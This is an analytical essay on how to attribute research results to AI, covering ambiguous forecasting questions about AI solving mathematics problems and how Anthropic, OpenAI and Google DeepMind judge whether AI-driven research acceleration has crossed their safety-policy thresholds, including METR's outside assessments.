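Ambiguity also makes forecasters appear to disagree about AI when they disagree about what a question means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper on LEAP's first results, finds that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, with each expert's own uncertainty making up the rest. On the Millennium question, a quarter of the experts gave 2030 at least a 50% chance and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Part of that gap reflects different opinions about AI, such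 as whether to believe Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. The two readings of "substantially assist" also contribute to the gap. LEAP can describe both causes from what forecasters wrote, but measuring how much each contributes would require asking everyone to forecast each reading separately.

The same difficulty arises with medicines. LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from "AI-discovered" ones by 2040. The median forecast was 15% among the public, 25% among experts and 45% among superforecasters. One panellist wondered whether older statistical methods such as random forests counted as AI. If they do, many drugs qualify, and a superforecaster who counted them could give a higher forecast than a member of the public who didn't, while being less optimistic about modern AI.

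An ambiguous question can do lasting damage to a forecaster's track record. Suppose two forecasters have each answered 19 clear questions with an average Brier score of 0.15. On the twentieth, one forecasts 0.85 based on a lenient reading, and the other forecasts 0.15 based on a strict one. If the resolver applies the strict reading and answers No, the first forecaster's average becomes 0.179 and the second's becomes 0.144. This difference of 0.035, caused by one ambiguous question in 20, is more than twice the difference between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) on the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues used to compare AI forecasters.

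Asking more questions would average out the errors caused by ambiguity if those errors were independent, but questions about AI discoveries tend to be ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster who habitually assumes the lenient reading will score worse on all of them if the resolvers are strict. Annulling the questions protects her from unfair scores, but it also removes some of the events that would best identify people who understood where AI was going.

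### Epoch AI changes its rule

Judges can also change their minds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for open problems tracks unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and records how the research group decides whether humans or AI solved each one. On August 11, 2026, it marked a problem about M23, another of the large symmetrical structures that group theorists study, as solved by humans. Epoch AI required AI to have contributed the core ideas unambiguously, and one author had said it would be practically impossible to "draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning.

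The next day Epoch AI provisionally marked a different problem as solved by AI. The problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher had credited three humans and Claude. Epoch AI said it would change the label if later reports showed that the humans had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

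Both teams included people and AI. Epoch AI relied heavily on what the authors wrote. The M23 authors openly said that the boundary between human and AI work was blurred, which counted against the AI. The other team published only a short announcement, so Epoch AI provisionally credited that result to AI. A rule like this gives developers a reason to say little about what their staff did.

On September 16 Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for results in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. Before then, it labelled collaborations "human" by default. The answer to a forecasting question that relied on Epoch AI's labels could therefore have changed from No to Yes without any new mathematics. The new label is an improvement because it preserves information that the old rule discarded,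 but a question that relies on somebody else's labels should give the date of the version it uses.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This ranking may be unreliable if ambiguity distorts forecasts as much as the example suggests.

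Most of Todd's evidence doesn't require anyone to decide whether a human deserves the credit for a result. He predicted that AI would score 32% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the same date, and AI had reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July. Test scores and revenue figures can still be wrong or misleading.

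Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by December 2027. He now calls that forecast "woefully off", writing that AI "seems to have" solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. He treats OpenAI's agents as the solver and doesn't discuss how much the staff's steering should reduce the agents' credit.

Another rule would reverse that verdict. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and his forecast matches its question and its first date. Under LEAP's criteria, the Clay Institute's two-year wait makes a Yes by the end of 2027 impossible for any proof published in 2026. His 7% would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.07², or about 0.005. If a Yes requires only that AI has in fact solved a problem, the score will be 0.93², or about 0.86. He is right to feel that he misjudged the technology, and LEAP would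 also be right to record the forecast as a good one.

His broader conclusion still holds after this change. He says that three of his five other forecasts for the panel fell within the range he had given, and that the two misses, both on tests, predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Even under the Clay Institute's rule, with a delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture, that date would be about 20 years too late. To defend the survey's answer, a judge would have to deny the agents any credit for Navier–Stokes and expect no other AI system to solve such a problem for decades.

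### Counting solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on December 2, 2026, reports that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year. The post describes the problems as solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance", and says that Alpöge resolved the Riemann hypothesis "working with internal Claude models". Counting both kinds of solution is a lenient rule, close to LEAP's "substantially assist".

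A strict rule for crediting AI would remove Riemann, and probably several other problems, from the list of AI's achievements, but it would hardly affect the main finding. The 32 problems were resolved in half a year, and a judge would have to exclude 28 of them to bring the total down to the old record for a full year. The problems are also resolved regardless of who gets the credit. Something changed in mathematics in 2026, and AI is the only plausible cause.

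The same analysis also compares the share of counterexamples among AI and human results, and a comparison between two groups depends on the rule for sorting them much more than a total does. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. djbinder therefore finds no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Suppose, hypothetically, that there were 60 AI results, 12 of them counterexamples. If a stricter judge moved 20 collaborations out of the AI group, and only two of those were counterexamples, the AI share would rise from 20% to 25% and match the human share. djbinder's conclusion would still stand, but there would no longer be a difference between the groups.

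OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows how requiring records affects a count. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. On that statement alone, nearly all of them would pass Manifold's test of fewer than ten instructions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines what OpenAI had published to support the statement.

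| Condition for counting a result | Number that count |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announced it | 372 |
| OpenAI says it fully solves the problem | about 234 |
| It comes with a complete proof in Lean | about 156 |
| Its prompt is public | 10 |

The last figure is so low because OpenAI released the prompts for only ten proofs, and it doesn't show how much people contributed to the other 362. A resolver who requires prompts would therefore measure disclosure as well as autonomy. The Lean figure also warrants caution because, when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

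The number of problems attempted could matter as much as the number solved. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so solving 372 is a success rate of about 9%, while an earlier announcement had given 45%. The same release would have given very different answers to a question about how many problems AI will solve and one about what share it can solve.

### A question with fewer gaps

The following question uses three Millennium problems for which nobody has an accepted solution.

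**Will an AI system produce the first complete proof or disproof of P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, made public between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028?**

1. **Human input.** People may choose the problem, supply computing and published work, move agents between tasks, pass one agent's output to another, and tell the system to continue or check its work. They may not give it an unpublished mathematical idea, propose an intermediate result, or tell it which approach looks promising.
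2. **Evidence.** Within 90 days of the announcement, the people who ran the system give the judges every prompt and every later human message. A written assurance isn't enough. If the messages don't arrive, that proof doesn't count.
3. **Correctness.** The proof passes Lean's checker, and two specialists confirm that the formal statement is the intended problem. No journal or prize committee has to accept it.
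4. **Novelty.** The judges spend six months looking for an earlier proof. The system may use known methods. The proof doesn't count if the records show that the system received the decisive step from somebody's unpublished work, including through its training data. Suspicion alone doesn't disqualify it.
5. **Judges.** Three mathematicians, named before forecasting opens, decide by majority vote before the end of 2029 and publish their reasons. None of them works for an AI developer or has a bet on the question. Two named substitutes stand by.

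The 2026 proofs make a reasonable test of these rules. The Riemann proof would fail the first rule, by Alpöge's own account. The Navier–Stokes proof would pass it if the messages contained only the kind of steering OpenAI describes, and fail if a staff member had told the agents which strategy to pursue. The judges might still disagree about a particular message, but they would be arguing about a document instead of the meaning of "independently".

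Under the second rule, a real discovery can resolve as No because a company won't share its prompts, so the forecast depends partly on corporate secrecy. Counting undocumented discoveries would be worse, because it would reward developers for withholding evidence. The judges can limit the harm by publishing which rule a proof failed, so that people interested in capability can distinguish a proof that needed human ideas from one whose owner kept the records private.

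### Whether tight wording measures the wrong thing

The main objection to a question like this is that hardly anyone wants to know the answer. They want to know whether AI is transforming mathematics, or whether it will soon do research that humans can't. If an AI proved the Hodge conjecture with one useful hint from a mathematician, the proof would matter enormously, but the question would resolve No. The Riemann proof may be the most important mathematical event of 2026, but it fails almost every strict wording in the table. Strict rules also go out of date. In 2020, nobody writing about a Millennium problem would have thought to say whether moving a group of agents from one problem to another counts as human help.

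There is some evidence that forecasters also prefer the looser wording. In November 2025, the loose "solved by AI" question had 230 forecasters and the "operating independently" question had 20. The first question is four years older, which explains part of the difference, but people are probably also more willing to forecast something they would mention to a friend.

A loosely worded forecasting question doesn't measure what people care about, because they care about different things. A safety official wants to know what a system can do with an ordinary user, while a journal editor wants to know how many submissions will contain ideas that none of the authors had. If the question is only whether "AI" will solve a problem, both get the same number and have to guess what it means.

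A better answer to the objection is to ask several narrow questions together. The question above could be asked alongside a second that replaces the rule on human input with LEAP's test, in which judges decide whether the proof would probably have been impossible without AI. The Riemann proof would very probably pass that test. A third could ask whether the same system solves a fixed set of less famous problems from one prompt each, with every failure counted. This takes more work, and each question will attract fewer people. But readers can combine the three forecasts of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.85 using weights that suit their decision, which they can't do with the 0.51 alone because the three forecasts can't be recovered from it.

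## Policy triggers: when AI research capability crosses a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each specified how much AI research (the work of building better AI systems) their systems must be able to do before the company takes extra precautions. They single out AI research because a system that speeds it up could lead to other dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, before anyone is ready for them.

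Deciding whether a company has reached its threshold is an attribution problem across a whole laboratory. If the company's models start to improve twice as fast, the cause could be AI doing more of the research, or it could be extra staff and computing power.

### What counts as reaching a threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), meeting either of two conditions is enough to cross the threshold. The substitution condition is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration condition is that Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, or expects them to. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research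 must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make that computing three times as effective. The combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because progress also depends on other things. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either.

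The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can carry out AI research without people. OpenAI would judge that a model had reached this level if it had a superhuman research agent, or if, for several months, developing a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

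Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version had two for AI research. The first would be reached when AI had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second when a model could do all the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, still has critical capability levels for AI research.

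| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | All of them | At Critical | Any one team |
| Speeding up progress | Twofold | Fivefold, at Critical | Substantially, with no number |
| Working alone | Only under the substitution condition | Only at Critical | Only when replacing a team |
| What the company does | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
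| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, but not before it develops the model further.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy commits it to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

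Anthropic's rule on outside review requires the company to commission a full review if it both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and withholds important information from the public version of its risk report. If the company wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold, it also avoids the compulsory review that might have corrected the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can still ask for a review.

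The law adds little detail. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much automated research is too much. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with its AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for serious risks, but sets no threshold. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for this legislation, so it is unsurprising that lawmakers left the threshold to the companies.

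### Anthropic changes its verdict

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought were too coarse.

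Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "less than two" was accurate but gave the public very little information.

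In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

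Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a broader METR investigation, in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

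METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

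METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72, and the pace without it would have been about 1.18. AI alone would then not have doubled progress. But Anthropic's policy only requires that a doubling be substantially due to AI, so a pace of 2 would qualify if AI caused the same share of the increase.

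News reports left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

On November 9 Anthropic published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a revised prospectus, a document for prospective investors, announcing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. But Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind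 the second statement, so outsiders can't check it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

OpenAI also judges its own models, and in August 2025 it found that GPT-5 had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company decides this alone. OpenAI's published assessment of the later GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

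### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remark

In October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the main evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and although Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

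On November 29 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means AI helping to build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was speaking to the Financial Times. He didn't claim that the process ran without people.

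The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose AI research has become harder, and without AI's help its pace would have fallen to 0.8 of its old level. If AI makes research 1.25 times as fast, the pace is 0.8 × 1.25, or 1. The capability index keeps rising at its usual rate, and the company truthfully reports no speed-up. But AI is a major factor under the removal test, since progress would have been a fifth slower without it.

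The statements may also cover different periods and different kinds of progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, starting with Argon, and Kavukcuoglu could have been thinking partly of the three later ones. He also credited self-improvement with the faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without their abilities growing faster.

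The explanations are harder to reconcile for Argon itself. The October account attributes Argon's unusually high score to computing power and organisational investment, while Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests that AI's help was an important part of the Gemini 4 results. The two don't contradict each other outright, because "major factor" is vague. To settle the matter, Google DeepMind would have to publish its index for the later models and an estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI.

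### What 88% implies about speed

Converting the 88% figure into a speed-up requires assumptions about time. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of human time, the 12% that no longer need a person now take none, and the other 88% take as long as before. The same work then takes 0.88 times as long, so the team works 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as fast.

The assumption about the other 88% is the least realistic, because "steer or contribute" could cover both a programmer who rewrites the code and one who types a single sentence of guidance. Changing this assumption makes a large difference.

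| Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 12% of changes take no human time; 88% take as long as before | 1/0.88 = 1.14 |
| 12% take no human time; 88% take half as long | 1/0.44 = 2.27 |
| 12% take no human time and 88% take half as long, but coding is only 40% of the team's work and the rest takes as long as before | 1/0.776 = 1.29 |

The share of changes that involve a human could therefore be the same whether work sped up slightly or more than doubled in speed. It could also mislead in the other direction if the 12% were mostly trivial changes that never took much time.

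### What remains after computing power and staff

Another approach is to measure the growth in a laboratory's output and remove the part due to causes other than AI. Suppose output grew 1.5 times in a year, while computing power grew 1.3 times and staff 1.1 times. If output rises in proportion to each, these two causes alone would have multiplied it by 1.3 × 1.1, or 1.43. This approach attributes the remaining factor of 1.5/1.43, or about 1.05, to AI.

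This calculation assumes that doubling both computing power and staff would quadruple output, which is a generous estimate of their effect. If output instead rose with the square root of each, the growth in computing power and staff would explain a factor of only about 1.2, leaving 1.25 for AI. The laboratory is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of an assumption that is very hard to check.

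The part left over also includes anything else that changed, such as a good idea from a human researcher, so it isn't purely AI's contribution. But removing the growth in computing could hide some of what AI did, because AI agents run on computing power and part of that growth may be growth in AI labour. Google DeepMind's explanation of Argon's score has the same problem. An outsider would need to know how much of the extra computing went into training the model and how much into running AI systems that helped with the research.

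### Missed thresholds and false alarms

A company can stay below a threshold because people are still nominally in charge. If a programmer approves 200 changes a day but reads hardly any of them, the laboratory's research doesn't count as fully automated. Anthropic's policy has one condition for AI that can replace its researchers and another for AI that helps double its progress. The company says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to meeting the first, but it expects AI to meet the second. If the policy had only the first condition, the company would still be below the threshold.

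*ZGCM-1* offers a small example of how this could happen. Its developers rated AI's autonomy in their own work higher for running experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. A large laboratory that divided its work this way could speed up considerably and still need human researchers for the parts AI does less well.

A company or government can raise a false alarm by acting on a result that depended on experts, as the Riemann proof depended on Levent Alpöge. For example, an AI agent might find a training method that cuts costs by a third after a senior researcher has told it which family of methods to try. Counting this as the work of a superhuman research agent would credit the system with the researcher's judgement. A replacement test, in which other engineers use the same agent, would help show how much of the ability was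 the researcher's.

Crediting AI with an acceleration that has another cause would also produce a false alarm. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, so an official who had acted on the trend alone might have been wrong about its cause.

How sure a company should be before acting depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If missing a crossing would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has crossed the threshold. At exactly 10%, the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). On that basis, METR's view in the July case, that a crossing was plausible but probably hadn't happened, could have been enough to justify precautions. Anthropic's policy accepts a merely plausible explanation for a doubling, but the company must observe or expect the doubling itself.

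The precautions can start at different points. Keeping better logs takes little effort and would be useful even after a false alarm, while delaying a model is disruptive. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding measures.

### Why companies may understate or overstate AI's role

A company has reasons to deny that it has reached a threshold. Extra security costs money, outside reviewers may see trade secrets, and any delay helps competitors. If the company reports the share of work involving humans, it can raise that share by requiring somebody to approve each change, even if the approval is only a formality.

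A laboratory also has reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors, customers and potential hires may find it more attractive if its systems appear to be building their own successors. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up appeared in a safety report, and Kavukcuoglu's more enthusiastic remark in a newspaper interview. This pattern fits the incentives, but it isn't evidence that either statement is false.

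Anthropic's prospectus is a more complicated case because a faster research programme may appeal to investors, but a company selling shares can also face legal trouble if it leaves out an important risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. He notes that the company's first filing, on October 26, warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

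Anthropic has proposed going beyond precautions for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish policy ideas about how fast AI development should proceed. Any rule about pace would make it even more important to know how much AI contributes to that pace.

### Measuring the speed-up

The most direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving. This works regardless of who is nominally in charge, so it avoids the problem with counting human approvals. Google DeepMind's framework also points out that outsiders might try harder than the company to get dangerous biological advice out of a model, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research. The company's own progress is therefore good evidence of what its models can contribute.

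Measurements of progress lag behind the research, however, because nobody can test a model until the research behind it is done. The results also depend on the choice of tests, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows, and they don't identify what caused a speed-up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR staff warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

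Trials with and without AI identify the cause better because they apply the removal test directly. Researchers randomly assign similar tasks to people who may use AI and people who may not, then compare the results. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, but the developers' error is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

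A more recent survey by METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase in code still implied that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

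Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a useful way to make claims about AI productivity gains precise. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy without AI if every employee instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

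Trials also have limits. Tasks that take a few hours may not represent research that takes months, and a company is unlikely to make half its researchers work without AI for long. Trials also measure productivity, while Anthropic's threshold concerns progress. If computing power limits the research, people who work twice as fast may spend more of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Outside assessors with access to records can use both kinds of evidence and check how a company has presented it. For example, METR calculated a figure of 1.97, but readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known how close the company was to two. Access isn't enough if the assessor can't publish what it finds. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying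 the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. An assessor could make the 88% figure far more informative, without publishing secrets, by taking a random sample of code changes and recording how long people spent on each and whether they supplied an idea, corrected a mistake or only gave approval. Comparing those times with the times for similar changes from before the company used AI agents would show whether its programmers are closer to the 1.14 or the 2.27 in the table. To establish how much faster the research itself is going, the assessor would also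 need records of how the company chose its experiments, and who or what proposed the ones that worked.
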